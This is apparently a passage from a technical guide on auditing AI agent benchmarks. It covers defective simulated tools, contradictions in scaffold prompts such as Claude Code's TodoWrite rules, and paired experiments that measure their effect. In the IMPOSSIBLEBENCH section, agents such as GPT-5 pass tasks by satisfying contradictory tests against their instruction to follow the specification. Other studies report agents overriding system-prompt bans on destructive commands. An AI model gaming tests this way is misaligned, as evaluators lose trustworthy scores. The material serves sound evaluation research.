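The audit considers tasks, runs and verdicts separately to judge how the defect affects the success rate. A task is exposed if its grader reads data that the defect affects. A run reaches the defect if the agent calls the tool under the condition that triggers it, which here is an inactive line. A verdict changes if the grader would return a different result with the tool repaired.

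Exposure is wide. Of 2,285 telecom tasks, 1,135 have a grader that reads the affected data. (The 2,285 are the full generated set, and tau2-bench's own paper evaluates only about 114 of them.)

The researchers replayed five reference solutions to check for this defect, and none reached it. Five is a small sample, but they also found that all 1,120 reference solutions that use the tool make the same call, so none of them adds data to an inactive line.

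The researchers then built paths that do reach the defect by changing each of the 1,120 reference solutions to suspend the line just before the call to `refuel_data` and restore it just after. The grader passed all 1,120 with the faulty tool and failed all of them with the repaired tool, which refuses the call. When the researchers suspended the line without restoring it, the verdict differed between the two tools on only 312 tasks. The other 808 failed with either tool because the suspension broke another of the task's checks.

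These results show that the grader can reward a forbidden action, but not how often it does, because the researchers made one path per task and put the triggering situation into every path. The number 1,120 is just how many reference solutions they edited.

The failures with the repaired tool show how the grader treats one sequence of actions, but they do not predict how an agent would score. The experiment used a fixed script, which carries on after an error. An agent that gets the same error could restore the line, add the data and pass.

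The researchers had no recorded agent runs available, so they could not measure how often agents reached the defect. An auditor with transcripts can search for calls to `refuel_data` and check the line's status at each one. The share of runs that reached the defect is the most it can have changed the success rate, because fixing it would not affect the other runs. If 4 out of 500 runs reached it, the distortion is at most 0.8 percentage points.

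Two other defects show how little an exposure count says by itself:

| Defective tool | Exposed tasks | Reference solutions that call the tool | Verdicts that changed on constructed paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tau2-bench telecom, adding data | 1,135 of 2,285 | 1,120 | 1,120 of 1,120 |
| Tau2-bench airline, cancelling a booking | 50 of 50 | 7 | 0 of 6 |
| AgentDojo travel, renting a car | 19 of 20 | 0 | Not tested |

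All 50 airline tasks count as exposed because the grader compares the entire database with the one that the reference solution produces. The tool failed to free the seats on all six paths that booked a flight and then cancelled it. No verdict changed, because the extra booking already made the database differ from the expected one, so the runs failed with either tool.

The script counted 19 tasks as exposed for the car rental tool. It included 18 of them as a precaution because it couldn't determine what their graders read. No travel task in the benchmark requires a car rental.

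The researchers gave no exposure count for MedAgentBench. Its graders never read the record that a write should have created, so there is nothing to trace.

### What the checking program misses

The researchers found seven of their first eight defects by reading the source code, and a simple scanner, which also reads code without running it, found the eighth. The program that calls the tools found none of them but confirmed several.

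To measure how much the program misses, the researchers put 51 artificial faults into real tools. It caught 11. Another 33 were clear misses, and the remaining 7 ended in errors or could not be tested. The results varied a lot by class:

| Injected fault | Caught | Injected |
|---|---|---|
| Phantom effect | 5 | 7 |
| Unenforced precondition | 1 | 7 |
| Ignored argument | 4 | 21 |
| Partial effect | 1 | 8 |
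| Invariant break | 0 | 8 |

There was nothing to inject for reset leaks, because none of the tool files contains a function that restores the original state.

For 29 of the 33 misses, the researchers had written a condition that covered the fault, but no test call revealed a difference in behaviour. Some of these faults may have had no effect at all. More varied test calls would therefore probably help more than a longer list of conditions. For example, the defect in AgentDojo's banking tool appears only when the new value is false. An auditor should give each setting at least two different values, including false and zero where the tool allows them, and call the tool once in every situation that its description forbids.

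False alarms were less of a problem. All 25 flags that the program raised in the fault-injection test were correct, but it flagged two of five harmless cases that the researchers had designed to look like defects. In one, the call set a passenger's baggage count to its existing value, and because the record didn't change, the program flagged the tool for ignoring the setting.

The program also could not test some conditions. When the researchers ran it on 12 AgentDojo tools they had not yet audited, 14 of 65 condition checks produced no result. The program crashed on three of the tools because it could not handle a list as an input. It did find one new defect, in a calendar tool that is described as removing cancelled events from view but leaves them in the listings.

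With those 12, the researchers had covered all 25 AgentDojo tools that change data. At least 5 of the 25 do not behave as described, and there may be more because the program misses so much. This count applies only to AgentDojo. The researchers added MedAgentBench and tau2-bench to the audit because they already knew of defects in them, so the totals can't be used to estimate how common tool defects are across benchmarks.

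Reading the code was so productive that it makes sense to start there. The confirmed defects left visible signs, such as a commented-out check, an unused parameter, a success message returned whatever happens, and, in the flight cancellation tool, a comment reading "Seats release not implemented!!!" The scanner looks for patterns like these, and it flagged 14 of the 17 confirmed places in the code, with 9 false alarms. That overstates how well it would do on unfamiliar code, because the researchers had based several of its checks on defects they already knew. Test calls can then confirm a suspicion and show a sceptical maintainer exactly what happens.

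### Is a simplification harmless if the agent knows about it?

Every simulated tool leaves something out, so an auditor needs a way to tell acceptable simplifications from defects. The researchers consider a simplification harmless if the agent has been told about it, so they advise maintainers to disclose each deliberate simplification where the agent will read it.

Following the rule would only partly fix MedAgentBench. If the harness replied that it had recorded the request without executing it, an agent that looked for its order would understand why it was missing. But an agent that used the wrong address still wouldn't find out, because the reply would be the same for good and bad requests. The success rate would also still count requests that were never executed.

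In the telecom tasks, disclosing the tool's behavior could make things worse. The agent already has the rule that the line must be active. A note that the tool doesn't enforce it would reveal that rule-breaking calls succeed, and the grader would still pass the result.

Extra information can also make a task easier. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) compares two repairs of Terminal-Bench 2.0, which had 11 tasks whose instructions and tests disagreed. The company Z.ai generally rewrote the instruction to state what the test checks. Terminal-Bench 2.1 more often changed the test to accept any correct solution, on the grounds that telling the agent what the test checks gives away part of the answer. Z.ai also added a note to five tasks telling the agent that it cannot process images. The note suits one set-up but would mislead an agent that can process them.

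So disclosing a simplification is good practice, but it is a poor test of whether the simplification is harmless. It is better to ask whether the real system would have given the agent information it needed, and whether the verdict would be the same if the tool behaved like the real one. The missing seat release is harmless on the current airline tasks, because no reference solution cancels a booking made during the task. MedAgentBench's success message is not harmless, because the real system would have given the agent information it needed.

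Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend that the environment answer as the real system would. They are right that a refused request leaves nothing to reset, so the 90-second restart is no reason to hide refusals. But the harness has to send a request to learn whether the server will refuse it, and any accepted request would change the records. The harness would then have to delete those entries, as Bellibatlu and colleagues did with their own test order.

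### Reports to the maintainers

The researchers reported their findings on 12 September 2026 as issue 10 in MedAgentBench's repository, issue 541 in tau2-bench's and issue 194 in AgentDojo's. They had checked that day that the main defects were still in the current code. They added the later AgentDojo findings on 24 September. MM-ToolSandbox does not accept outside reports. The published audit mentions no reply or fix from any of the maintainers, so anyone planning to rely on the findings can check those three issues for one first.

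A newer version of a benchmark may keep the same defect. Bellibatlu and colleagues note that MedAgentBench's second version has a new scaffold, in which agents no longer write their requests by hand. That should prevent many of the wrong addresses, but the environment is unchanged, so it still doesn't carry out the writes.

Copies of a benchmark need a separate check because a fix in the original repository may not reach them. Inspect Evals' *Tau2*, for example, is a version of tau2-bench for the Inspect evaluation framework. The auditor should open `refuel_data` in the copy that produced the score and see whether the check on the line's status is active.

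## Find contradictions in the prompts

Even with accurate tools, an agent can't follow instructions that conflict. In early 2026, the prompt of the coding scaffold Claude Code included an instruction to "ALWAYS use" TodoWrite, a tool that keeps a to-do list. Its instructions for committing code (saving a set of changes to the project's history) included "NEVER use TodoWrite". An agent that commits code has to break one of these rules. In *Arbiter*, Mason (2026) found this conflict by comparing passages of the prompt with one another, and an auditor can do the same with the prompts in an agent evaluation.

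### Where the two sides stand

Both sides of the TodoWrite conflict are in one prompt. In other contradictions, one side is in the task instruction, a tool description, the environment or the grader. By sorting contradictions by location, the auditor can see which texts to compare.

A prompt can easily contradict itself when its parts come from different sources. Google's coding agent Gemini CLI, for example, assembles its prompt from modules. One rule requires a sentence of explanation before every tool call, while another limits output to fewer than three lines and bans routine narration of tool use. Each rule is reasonable alone, but according to Mason, an agent can't follow both on a task that takes several tool calls.

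A scaffold's prompt can also conflict with the task instruction. A likely case is Z.ai's note about images in five Terminal-Bench tasks. *Benchmarks as Software* reports that Z.ai prepared the tasks to run in Claude Code and that the note also forbids the agent to open images or PDFs with the Read tool. But the Claude Code prompt that Mason examined bans the shell tool, Bash, for file operations, so an agent that needs the contents of a PDF may have no permitted way to get them. Neither Mason nor *Benchmarks as Software* describes this as a contradiction, and Z.ai may have used a different version of Claude Code, so an auditor would have to check the exact prompt before counting it as one.

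Gemini CLI also has a conflict between a prompt and a tool. Its `save_memory` tool stores a user's lasting preferences. When the conversation grows too long, a separate prompt has the model compress it into a fixed set of fields, which become the agent's only memory. None of these fields is for saved preferences, so a model that follows the prompt exactly will drop them. Mason cites a Google bug report as independent confirmation, but that report concerned an endless loop in the compression step and Google's fix did not touch saved preferences, so the loss remains a prediction from reading the text.

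*Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) documents a false success message in MedAgentBench. This is a different problem from a contradictory prompt, because the message gives the agent false information rather than two incompatible demands.

A prompt can conflict with the environment the agent works in. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an instruction to inspect a project's history with `git log` in a container that has no git and only a snapshot of the code, but it doesn't name a task. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a confirmed case in ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 scientific data-analysis tasks. The instruction for task 29 names the data file `ecg_1000hz.csv`, while the reference solution reads `bio_eventrelated_100hz.csv`. The paper suggests changing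 the name in the instruction to that of the file packaged with the task, which implies that the agent never receives the file it is told to use. Even if it had both files, an agent that followed the instruction would probably fail, because ScienceAgentBench's graders compare its output with the reference solution's.

In Task 12 of the same benchmark, the prompt requires a ranked list of drugs with one SMILES string (a text notation for molecules) per line, but the grader checks for drug names, such as "Foscarnet". An agent therefore fails this check if it writes correct SMILES strings, and can pass it by ignoring the requested format and writing names.

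The benchmark's authors and nine subject experts missed both defects in several rounds of review, perhaps because the conflicting files each look sensible when read alone. Tu and colleagues found the defects with BenchGuard, an auditing program that uses language models, and the benchmark's authors then confirmed them.

Tu and colleagues classify defects by the part that needs fixing, so they count the wrong file name as an instruction defect and the drug names as a grader defect. This classification is useful once someone has decided whether the instruction or the grader is right. For task 12, though, they propose either changing the grader to accept SMILES or changing the instruction to request names. Recording both locations during the search avoids deciding too early which one to fix.

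### Contradiction, missing information and ambiguity

To tell a contradiction from other faults, an auditor can try to describe one result that satisfies both the instruction and the grader. No such result exists for task 12, because the instruction calls for a list of SMILES strings and the grader requires names.

If the prompt leaves out a requirement, a passing result is still possible, but the agent doesn't know everything it has to do. In Terminal-Bench 2.0's `query-optimize` task, the grader required the database file to remain byte-for-byte identical, but the instruction didn't include this requirement. An agent could still meet it by happening to leave the file alone. Half of the attempts in the *Benchmarks as Software* evaluation passed before the maintainers added the requirement to the instruction.

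An ambiguous instruction has more than one reasonable reading, and the grader may accept only one of them. For example, a question in the bioinformatics benchmark BIXBench used the word "benign" without specifying whether "likely benign" counted. Sometimes the agent's environment shows which reading is intended. When OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro, it gave its investigator agents access to each task's code so they could distinguish ambiguity that the surrounding code resolves from requirements that nobody could reasonably infer. An auditor should check the files available to the agent before calling an ambiguous instruction defective.

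Some prompts are contradictory only under certain interpretations. For *ConInstruct*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a set of deliberately contradictory instructions and had annotators revise any conflict that depended on interpretation. One example asked for 150 to 200 words and also for a brief response. This prompt is better labeled ambiguous, since 150 words can reasonably count as brief.

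Published counts often mix contradictions with other problems. *Benchmarks as Software* found a mismatch between instruction and grader in 16 of the 28 Terminal-Bench tasks that needed repair, but some of the 16 may not be contradictions, because the category includes hidden requirements and overly specific tests. Wang and colleagues likewise put missing, ambiguous and misleading instructions into one category. OpenAI separates "misleading" prompts, including those that contradict the tests, from underspecified ones.

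Experts revised 17 of 50 BIXBench tasks, and Tu and colleagues counted 24 separate issues behind those revisions. Twenty-one were incomplete or ambiguous instructions, three were errors in the reference answer or its method, and none was a contradiction. This is a small sample from one benchmark, but auditors will probably find more missing information than outright contradictions.

### Why the conflict raises no error

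Unlike a compiler, which rejects many kinds of inconsistent code, a language model has no check for contradictory instructions. It usually follows one of them and continues, and the grader returns a normal verdict.

*Silent Arbitration* (Lee, Kum and colleagues, 2026) tested how often models mention such a conflict. Five small and mid-sized models received prompts that assigned two opposing roles, such as an advocate for buyers and one for sellers, with equal authority and no priority rule. When asked directly whether the two roles were compatible, the models acknowledged the conflict 72% of the time. When they answered ordinary questions under the same prompts, they stated the conflict in only 22% of responses, mentioned some tension in another 36%, and gave no sign of it in 42%. They followed one role and dropped the other in 45% of responses, and refused in 2%.

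He and colleagues found the same pattern with more concrete demands, such as an email that must have exactly five sentences and also at least ten. With one or two conflicts in the instruction, GPT-4o answered without comment 97.5% of the time. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did best, but it alerted the user in only 45% of cases, asking for clarification in 36% and resolving the conflict itself and saying so in 9%.

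Both studies tested single replies without tools, using models that are no longer the strongest available. Newer models may mention conflicts more often. But in an unattended benchmark run, nobody answers a request for clarification, so an agent that stops to ask will probably fail the task. A grader that checks only the final files also misses any warning in the agent's messages. Mason found that the prompts of Claude Code, Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex CLI all include instructions both to keep going until the task is complete and to ask before acting if the task is ambiguous.

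Where a conflict is located also affects whether the agent can notice it. In ScienceAgentBench's task 12, the agent never sees the grader, so even a model that reports every conflict it notices would miss this one. But a missing file or command produces an error during the run. A capable agent may then find a substitute and continue, so the problem shows up in the transcript but not in the success rate.

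An auditor can use a model to check for conflicts, even the model under test, as long as the check is separate from the task. Many of the models in both studies recognised most conflicts when asked about them directly, so Mason goes too far in arguing that the agent that resolves a conflict cannot be the one that detects it. It helps to give the model the two passages and ask whether they conflict. He et al. found that conflicts between different kinds of requirement were harder for models to detect. On a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 92.7% on conflicts within one kind, such as two length limits, but 74.6% on conflicts between kinds.

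### How to search for contradictions

The search starts with the full prompt the model receives, printed from a real request made with the evaluation's settings. Source files may not be enough to reconstruct it. Mason had to write a program to assemble Gemini CLI's prompt and switched on every optional section, so the resulting 245 lines may combine rules that no evaluation uses together.

The system prompt, which holds the scaffold's standing instructions, may also leave out some of what the agent is told. Between versions 2.1.50 and 2.1.71, Claude Code moved tool definitions from the system prompt to a separate field of the request, so an auditor who prints only the system prompt will miss them. Prompts for special situations, such as Gemini CLI's compression prompt, appear only when something triggers them. An auditor doesn't need to reread everything for every task, but the task instruction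 still needs checking each time. In 49 Claude Code sessions that Mason recorded, the structure of the system prompt changed only between versions, apart from a section with details such as the working directory and the date.

The auditor then splits the text into blocks, each a continuous passage about one thing, and labels every block as a demand, a ban or advice. Blocks that only give information need no comparison at this stage, though they can still be wrong. Each label also needs a scope, meaning the tools, topics and situations the block covers. Some of Claude Code's rules would look like this:

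| Block | Label | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Use TodoWrite | Demand | TodoWrite, all work |
| Do not use TodoWrite | Ban | TodoWrite, commits |
| Make tool calls in parallel | Advice | Tool calls, all work |
| Follow these steps in order | Demand | Tool calls, commits |

Only blocks with overlapping scopes need comparing. The TodoWrite rules overlap during commits and contradict each other because one requires the tool and the other bans it. The rules on tool calls also overlap there, but an agent can set advice aside to follow a demand, so the only problem is unclear priority. Pairs of demands also need checking, since they can conflict too, as the five-sentence and ten-sentence requirements do.

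For each suspected contradiction, the auditor should look for a rule that settles it, such as the phrase "except when committing" after the general TodoWrite demand. If there isn't one, the auditor should look for a task in which both blocks apply. The TodoWrite conflict can't affect the score on a benchmark whose tasks never lead an agent to commit code.

The auditor can then compare the instruction with the task's container, reference solution and grader. In the container, the auditor can open every file and try every command that the instruction names. The reference solution should use the same files, and the instruction should state every name, format and threshold that the grader checks. Comparing the file names would have exposed the conflict in task 29, and comparing the grader's checks with the instruction would have exposed the one in task 12.

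Comparing only instructions whose scopes overlap saves a lot of work but can miss some interactions. *Instruction Bleed* (2026) tested an agent that scores job descriptions and found that editing one module of its prompt shifted a score produced by another module, which the edit should not have affected. Adding an unrelated 200-line module about recipes had no clear effect. This was interference between instructions, not a contradiction, but a search by scope could overlook it. Detecting such an effect requires running the agent with and without the edit.

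### What Arbiter found in one coding agent's prompt

Mason's Arbiter follows much the same procedure. For Claude Code version 2.1.50, it starts from 56 hand-labelled blocks and applies five rules to find demands that conflict with bans, overlapping rules, unclear priorities, unstated dependencies and word-for-word duplicates. Checking every block against every block under each rule would take 56 × 56 × 5 = 15,680 checks, or 7,700 if each pair of different blocks is counted only once. Filtering by scope and block type left 100 to 200 relevant pairs, few enough for one person to read.

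The search produced 21 patterns:

| Pattern | Count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contradiction | 4 | TodoWrite is compulsory in general but banned for commits |
| Scope overlap | 13 | The rule to read a file before editing it appears in three places with different wording |
| Priority ambiguity | 2 | General advice favours parallel tool calls, but commits have a fixed order |
| Implicit dependency | 2 | Planning mode restricts the editing tools, while a general rule bans Bash for file operations |

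All four contradictions concern TodoWrite. Two passages demand its use and two ban it, one for commits and the other for pull requests (proposals to merge code changes). Each demand conflicts with each ban, which makes four contradictions. An auditor could fairly count them as one problem, and limiting the general demand would resolve all four. Most of the overlaps are repetitions that were consistent when Mason read them, but a later edit to one copy could make them contradict each other.

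Mason describes 20 of the 21 patterns as statically detectable, meaning a program could find them by comparing scopes and labels without a language model. But the program would need labelled blocks, and here a person labelled them. Arbiter's rule for overlaps also uses a language model. The text gives the planning-mode restriction as the one pattern that isn't statically detectable, but the appendix marks that restriction as detectable and instead lists a conflict between brevity and the extra work of using TodoWrite.

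The 21 patterns also serve as Arbiter's answer key, and no second person labelled the prompt independently. The figure of 20 out of 21 is therefore Mason's judgement of how many patterns a program could detect. The study doesn't measure how many patterns Arbiter misses or how many false alarms it raises.

Mason also tried a more open-ended method on the prompts of Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. A series of language models read each prompt and noted anything interesting. Each model was given the earlier findings, told not to repeat them, and asked to judge whether another model should continue. This produced 152 findings, 116 of them about Claude Code, for $0.27 in model charges, excluding one model that Mason used through a subscription. The findings included many that were not contradictions, such as security gaps, unclear identities and patterns that the models rated merely "curious".

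In October 2026, after an external review, Mason corrected three statements about the method. The original paper stated that the readings continued until three models in a row advised stopping. That was true only for Claude Code, and the other two searches ended at the first vote to stop. This could matter a good deal, because on Claude Code's prompt two more models added 22 findings after the first such vote.

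The original paper also claimed that a person had reviewed every finding and that different models had confirmed one another's findings. Mason had read the findings but recorded no verdicts, and the models couldn't confirm earlier findings because they were told not to repeat them. So nobody can calculate what share of the 152 findings are real.

In the remaining correction, Mason now presents it as a hypothesis that different models find different kinds of problems. Any model told to avoid earlier findings will produce different ones, and Mason had not run the obvious control of having the same model read the prompt several times under the same instructions.

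Auditors would do best to treat the open-ended readings as an easy source of suspicions to check by hand. The evidence for the TodoWrite contradictions is much stronger, because anyone can read the two passages and see the conflict.

In Arbiter, Mason analysed the text of the prompts but did not test how agents behaved under them or measure success rates. Mason acknowledges that a contradiction may or may not lead to wrong behaviour. *Imperative Interference* (2026) uses the same 56 blocks and identifies 22 that a researcher can remove without breaking the tool definitions or the security policy. If one side of a contradiction is among those 22, running the agent with and without that block would show whether the contradiction changes the agent's behaviour.

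## Measure what a contradiction does to the agent

A contradiction in a prompt may have no effect on the success rate. The TodoWrite conflict in Claude Code's prompt can change whether an agent updates its to-do list before a commit, but a grader that checks only the committed code will give the same score either way. Only a controlled comparison of runs with and without the contradiction can show whether it changes the success rate.

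### A paired experiment

The model, scaffold, run settings and tasks stay the same, and only the prompt changes. The auditor should choose tasks on which both conflicting lines apply, because other tasks would dilute any effect. With the two lines labelled A and B, each task needs several attempts with each of these prompts:

| Prompt | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Both lines, as found, in two separate batches | The baseline, and how much identical runs differ by chance |
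| Line A only | What the agent does when nothing contradicts A |
| Line B only | What the agent does when nothing contradicts B |
| Both lines, in the opposite order | Whether position decides which line the agent follows |
| Both lines, with an unrelated line of equal length removed | Whether any edit of that size changes the result |
| Both lines, reworded with the same meaning | Whether the exact wording matters |

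The unrelated edit is a useful control because deleting line A not only ends the conflict but also shortens the prompt and moves every later line. Deleting an unrelated line of the same length, as close to A as possible, has the same side effects but leaves the conflict in place. If both deletions change the success rate by the same amount, there is no reason to blame the contradiction. *Instruction Bleed* shows that unrelated edits can affect results, since an edit to one part of a prompt shifted a score produced by another part.

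Comparing results with those from the single-line prompts shows whether the conflict itself lowers the pass rate. Suppose an agent passes a task in 62% of attempts with line A alone and in 50% with line B alone. If it gets both lines and follows A in three attempts out of four, it should pass about 0.75 × 62 + 0.25 × 50 = 59% of the time. Any other split between A and B would also give a rate between 50% and 62%. A rate of 40% would suggest that the conflict itself lowers the pass rate, perhaps because the agent stops to ask a question or wastes turns switching between the lines.

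Deleting a line also removes any benefit it had. Without the general instruction to use TodoWrite, an agent may plan differently throughout the task, not just when it commits. If the auditor wants to know what a repair would do, adding "except when committing" to the instruction makes a better comparison, because it removes the conflict and keeps the rest of the instruction.

For each attempt, the auditor should record which line the agent followed, whether it mentioned the conflict and whether it passed. Comparing the prompts task by task keeps differences in task difficulty from hiding the effect.

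If an instruction contradicts a grader that the agent can't see, the auditor can test a corrected grader on saved results. The auditor needs new runs only to test a corrected instruction.

### Which line the agent follows

The largest controlled study of conflicting instructions is *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026), which tested 14 open-weight models. The researchers wrote 1,080 scenarios with the help of a language model. Each has up to five instructions that no reply can satisfy together, such as five different naming styles for data fields. They kept the text of every instruction fixed and varied only how it reached the model, including its position, its label and its chat role (system message, user message or tool result). They also gave the models each instruction alone as a control. A program scored nearly 1.9 million replies.

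The order of the conflicting lines had a large effect, which depended on whether they were in the same message. When they were, 72 to 95% of the replies that followed one of the lines followed the first, depending on the model and whether it reasoned before answering. When the lines were in separate messages, only 23 to 63% did. An auditor who reverses two lines should therefore keep the message boundaries as they were, or the test will mix the effect of order with the effect of message placement.

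Based on these figures, the agent should usually follow the earlier of the two TodoWrite lines, since both are in one prompt. But Laddha and colleagues tested no Claude models, and their instructions conflict over a single choice, whereas the TodoWrite ban is a narrow exception to a general rule.

He and colleagues found the opposite order effect within a single instruction. They placed a new constraint either before or after the one it contradicted, using 100 instructions for each of three kinds of conflict. Models were more likely to satisfy whichever constraint came later. The two studies used different models and differently written prompts. He and colleagues also relied on GPT-4o to judge which constraint a reply satisfied, and it agreed with human labels in 90% of the cases they checked. It is unclear which difference explains the opposite results, so an auditor can't assume either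 order effect and has to run the reversed prompt.

Models may follow a later line over a policy in the system prompt, though developers often expect the system prompt to outrank everything else. In the study by Laddha and colleagues, Qwen 3 models followed an operator's policy placed first in the system message in only 6 to 17% of its conflicts with later lines, and Qwen 3.5 models did so in 12 to 42%. The two gpt-oss models, which OpenAI trained to rank system and developer messages above user messages, followed the policy in 63% and 76% of cases.

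Those percentages leave out replies that followed neither line. Counting every usable reply, including those in which the model took no action, lowers the gpt-oss figures to 35% and 51%. An agent that takes no action usually fails a benchmark task, so a model can show fairly high compliance in a compliance study and still fail many tasks because of the same conflict.

Moving a policy from one message to another can also change its effect, even when the wording stays the same. On tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, models followed the policy over the conflicting instruction 6 to 49 percentage points less often when it was in the system message than when it was labelled text in a user message. All three model families showed this drop, but their chat formats also put the tool definitions in the system or developer message, so moving the policy changed its position relative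 to those definitions too. The drop did not appear in formatting tasks, which offered no task tools.

### Conflicts inside coding scaffolds

*OCTOBENCH* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested conflicts in a more realistic setting, with eight models working on code through the scaffolds Claude Code, Kilo and Droid. Its conflict set, OctoBench-Conflict, has 32 tasks, each with one pair of contradictory instructions. The instructions come from the system prompt, the user's request or the project's documentation, such as a CLAUDE.md file. A language model read each transcript and decided which instruction the agent had followed.

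| Conflict | Result across the eight models |
|---|---|
| System prompt against project documentation | Followed the system prompt in 61 to 94% of cases |
| User's request against project documentation | Followed the user in 67 to 96% of cases |
| User's request against system prompt | Followed the user in 40 to 64% of cases |

When the documentation conflicted with either of the other sources, every model followed the other source more often. The exact percentages are less reliable than this pattern. Those for system prompt against documentation are consistent with six tasks attempted three times each, so one different outcome would change a model's figure by more than 5 points.

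Models can also respond very differently to conflicts of the same type, which the averages don't show. In one scenario, the system prompt banned emoji and the user asked for lots of them. In another, it banned `git reset --hard`, a command that can destroy work, and the user asked the agent to run it. ChatGLM-4.6 always obeyed the emoji ban and never obeyed the command ban. MiniMax-M2.1 did the reverse. An auditor could not have predicted these results from the two models' average preference for the system prompt, and so needs to test the particular contradiction in the evaluation.

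These rates, like those of Laddha and colleagues, measure which instruction an agent followed, but not whether it completed the coding task or how it would have done without the conflict. An agent might break a variable-naming rule in the documentation and still write code that passes every test.

### Noticing the conflict and mentioning it

An agent that detected a conflict and mentioned it would make the auditor's work much easier. Detecting a conflict is usually easier for an agent than mentioning it. In tests by He and colleagues, Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 87.3% on average at detecting a single conflict when asked, but alerted users less than half the time.

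Claude 3.5 Sonnet acknowledged a conflict in 32% of replies when the instruction contained one or two conflicts, and in 64% when it contained five or six. A model is therefore least likely to mention an accidental contradiction in a benchmark task when it is the only one.

Laddha and colleagues found even fewer warnings. At most 2.9% of the replies that followed one of two conflicting lines mentioned the conflict or hedged about it. They searched for fixed keywords, which can miss unusual phrasing, and their count would exclude replies that asked a question instead of acting. Still, an auditor who searches transcripts for complaints about the prompt will probably miss most contradictions.

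It is tempting to add a line to the prompt telling the agent to report conflicts. He and colleagues tried this, with a prompt that told models to ask for clarification when they found one:

| Model | Asked about a real conflict, without the added prompt | Asked about a real conflict, with it | Asked when there was no conflict, with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 96% | 40% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 96% | 53% |
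| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 82% | 28% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2% | 84% | 22% |

In an unattended evaluation, the questions in the last column would become failures on valid tasks. Newer models may raise fewer false alarms, but the prompt still belongs in a diagnostic run separate from the scored one.

### When the visible tests contradict the instruction

Some coding evaluations let the agent read the tests while it works. If a test contradicts the instruction, the agent can see the conflict and has to choose which to follow. *IMPOSSIBLEBENCH*, an anonymous submission to ICLR 2026, creates this conflict deliberately. It uses a language model to alter the tests in tasks from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. One version changes a single test to expect a value that the specification rules out, and the other adds a test that contradicts an existing one. The prompt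 tells the agent to put the specification first, so any pass means that the agent broke that instruction.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with a wrong expected value and 54% of those with two contradictory tests. It passed only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks with a wrong expected value. GPT-4.1 rarely passed, with only 13 passing transcripts from two scaffolds combined on the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests.

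For SWE-bench, the researchers discarded altered tests that the original solution or an empty code change could pass. They had no standard solutions for LiveCodeBench and did not run this check there, so some of the 2.9% could be honest solutions to badly altered tasks. The SWE-bench rates are much too high for a few faulty tasks to explain.

These results depend on the set-up, however. Agents could submit up to ten times and received feedback on the tests they had failed. Hiding the tests cut the pass rate to almost zero, although it also lowered scores on the original tasks. A contradiction in a hidden test will therefore make nearly every agent fail, but one in a visible test can let some agents pass while those that follow the specification fail. If 5% of a benchmark's tasks had contradictory visible tests and GPT-5 passed them at the same rate as the altered SWE-bench tasks, it would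 gain 2.7 to 3.8 percentage points over an agent that always followed the specification.

### Faulty guidance and task success

The compliance studies don't show how often the agent still reaches its goal. Fu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Beyond Blind Following* with a benchmark called MIRAGE. Each task gives the agent a clear, fixed goal along with guidance, such as directions or a recipe. The researchers introduced errors into the guidance or changed the environment so that correct guidance no longer applied, but they kept every task solvable.

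This problem is milder than a true prompt contradiction, because the agent can ignore the guidance and still succeed. It resembles a scaffold prompt with outdated advice about the environment. In one cooking task, the guide directed the agent to the farm for corn, but the corn there wasn't ripe. The agent found corn in the shop, declined to buy it because of the guide, and carried on without any corn.

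In the navigation tasks, incorrect guidance contained an unnecessary detour or a wrong number of steps. The success rates for five models in the same simple scaffold were:

| Model | Correct guidance | Incorrect guidance | No guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 85% | 72% | 30% |
| GPT-4o mini | 63% | 19% | 32% |
| Qwen3-14B | 58% | 24% | 10% |
| Llama-3-70B | 38% | 12% | 1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 58% | 31% | 32% |

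All five did worse with incorrect guidance than with correct guidance, by 13 to 44 points. Compared with no guidance, incorrect guidance helped GPT-4.1 mini by 42 points and hurt GPT-4o mini by 13, probably because most of the directions were still right and GPT-4.1 mini was better at recovering from the error.

The apparent effect of a faulty line depends on whether the auditor compares it with a corrected line or with no line. If the faulty line is partly useful, removing it could lower an agent's success rate and make the defect look beneficial. The corrected version is therefore the better baseline for estimating how much the defect has distorted a published score.

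The effect also varied with the kind of task. GPT-4.1 mini's large advantage disappeared in a dungeon game, where it scored 12% with incorrect guidance and 16% with none. GPT-4o mini scored 16% with incorrect guidance and 10% with none. With about 100 tasks per condition, differences this small could easily be chance.

Fu and colleagues also tried warning agents that the guidance might be wrong and giving them an example of how to recover. In cooking tasks where stored ingredients had gone missing, success rose from 48% to 60%. With perfect cooking guidance, success fell from 65% to 58% because agents began to doubt correct instructions. In navigation tasks with a wrong step count, success also fell, from 22% to 16%.

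### How much the wording matters by itself

Typos, formatting and tone can change what a model does even when the meaning stays the same, and the direction of the change often differs between models. One reworded prompt is therefore a weak control. Testing three or four rewordings of the conflicting lines gives a rough idea of how much results vary with wording alone. The auditor should treat the effect of removing the contradiction as real only if it clearly exceeds that variation.

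The text around an instruction can matter as much as its position. Laddha and colleagues placed short instructions, unchanged, inside realistic material such as an operator prompt of about 200 words. With the operator's policy at the start of the prompt, the added text lowered the two gpt-oss models' rate of following it in conflicts by 15 to 30 points. In a separate test, moving the policy from first to last raised the rate by 12 to 20 points. The tests used different sets of tasks, so the effects aren't strictly comparable, but they are close enough in size to show why a test with bare one-line instructions may not predict what happens in a full scaffold prompt.

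*IMPOSSIBLEBENCH* reports a more extreme case. Scores on the original LiveCodeBench tasks showed no statistically significant difference across four versions of the prompt. On the tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5's pass rate fell from 92% with a loose prompt to 1% with the strictest, and o3's fell from over 85% to 33%. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where a looser prompt raised GPT-5's rate from 54% to 66% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 50% to 55%.

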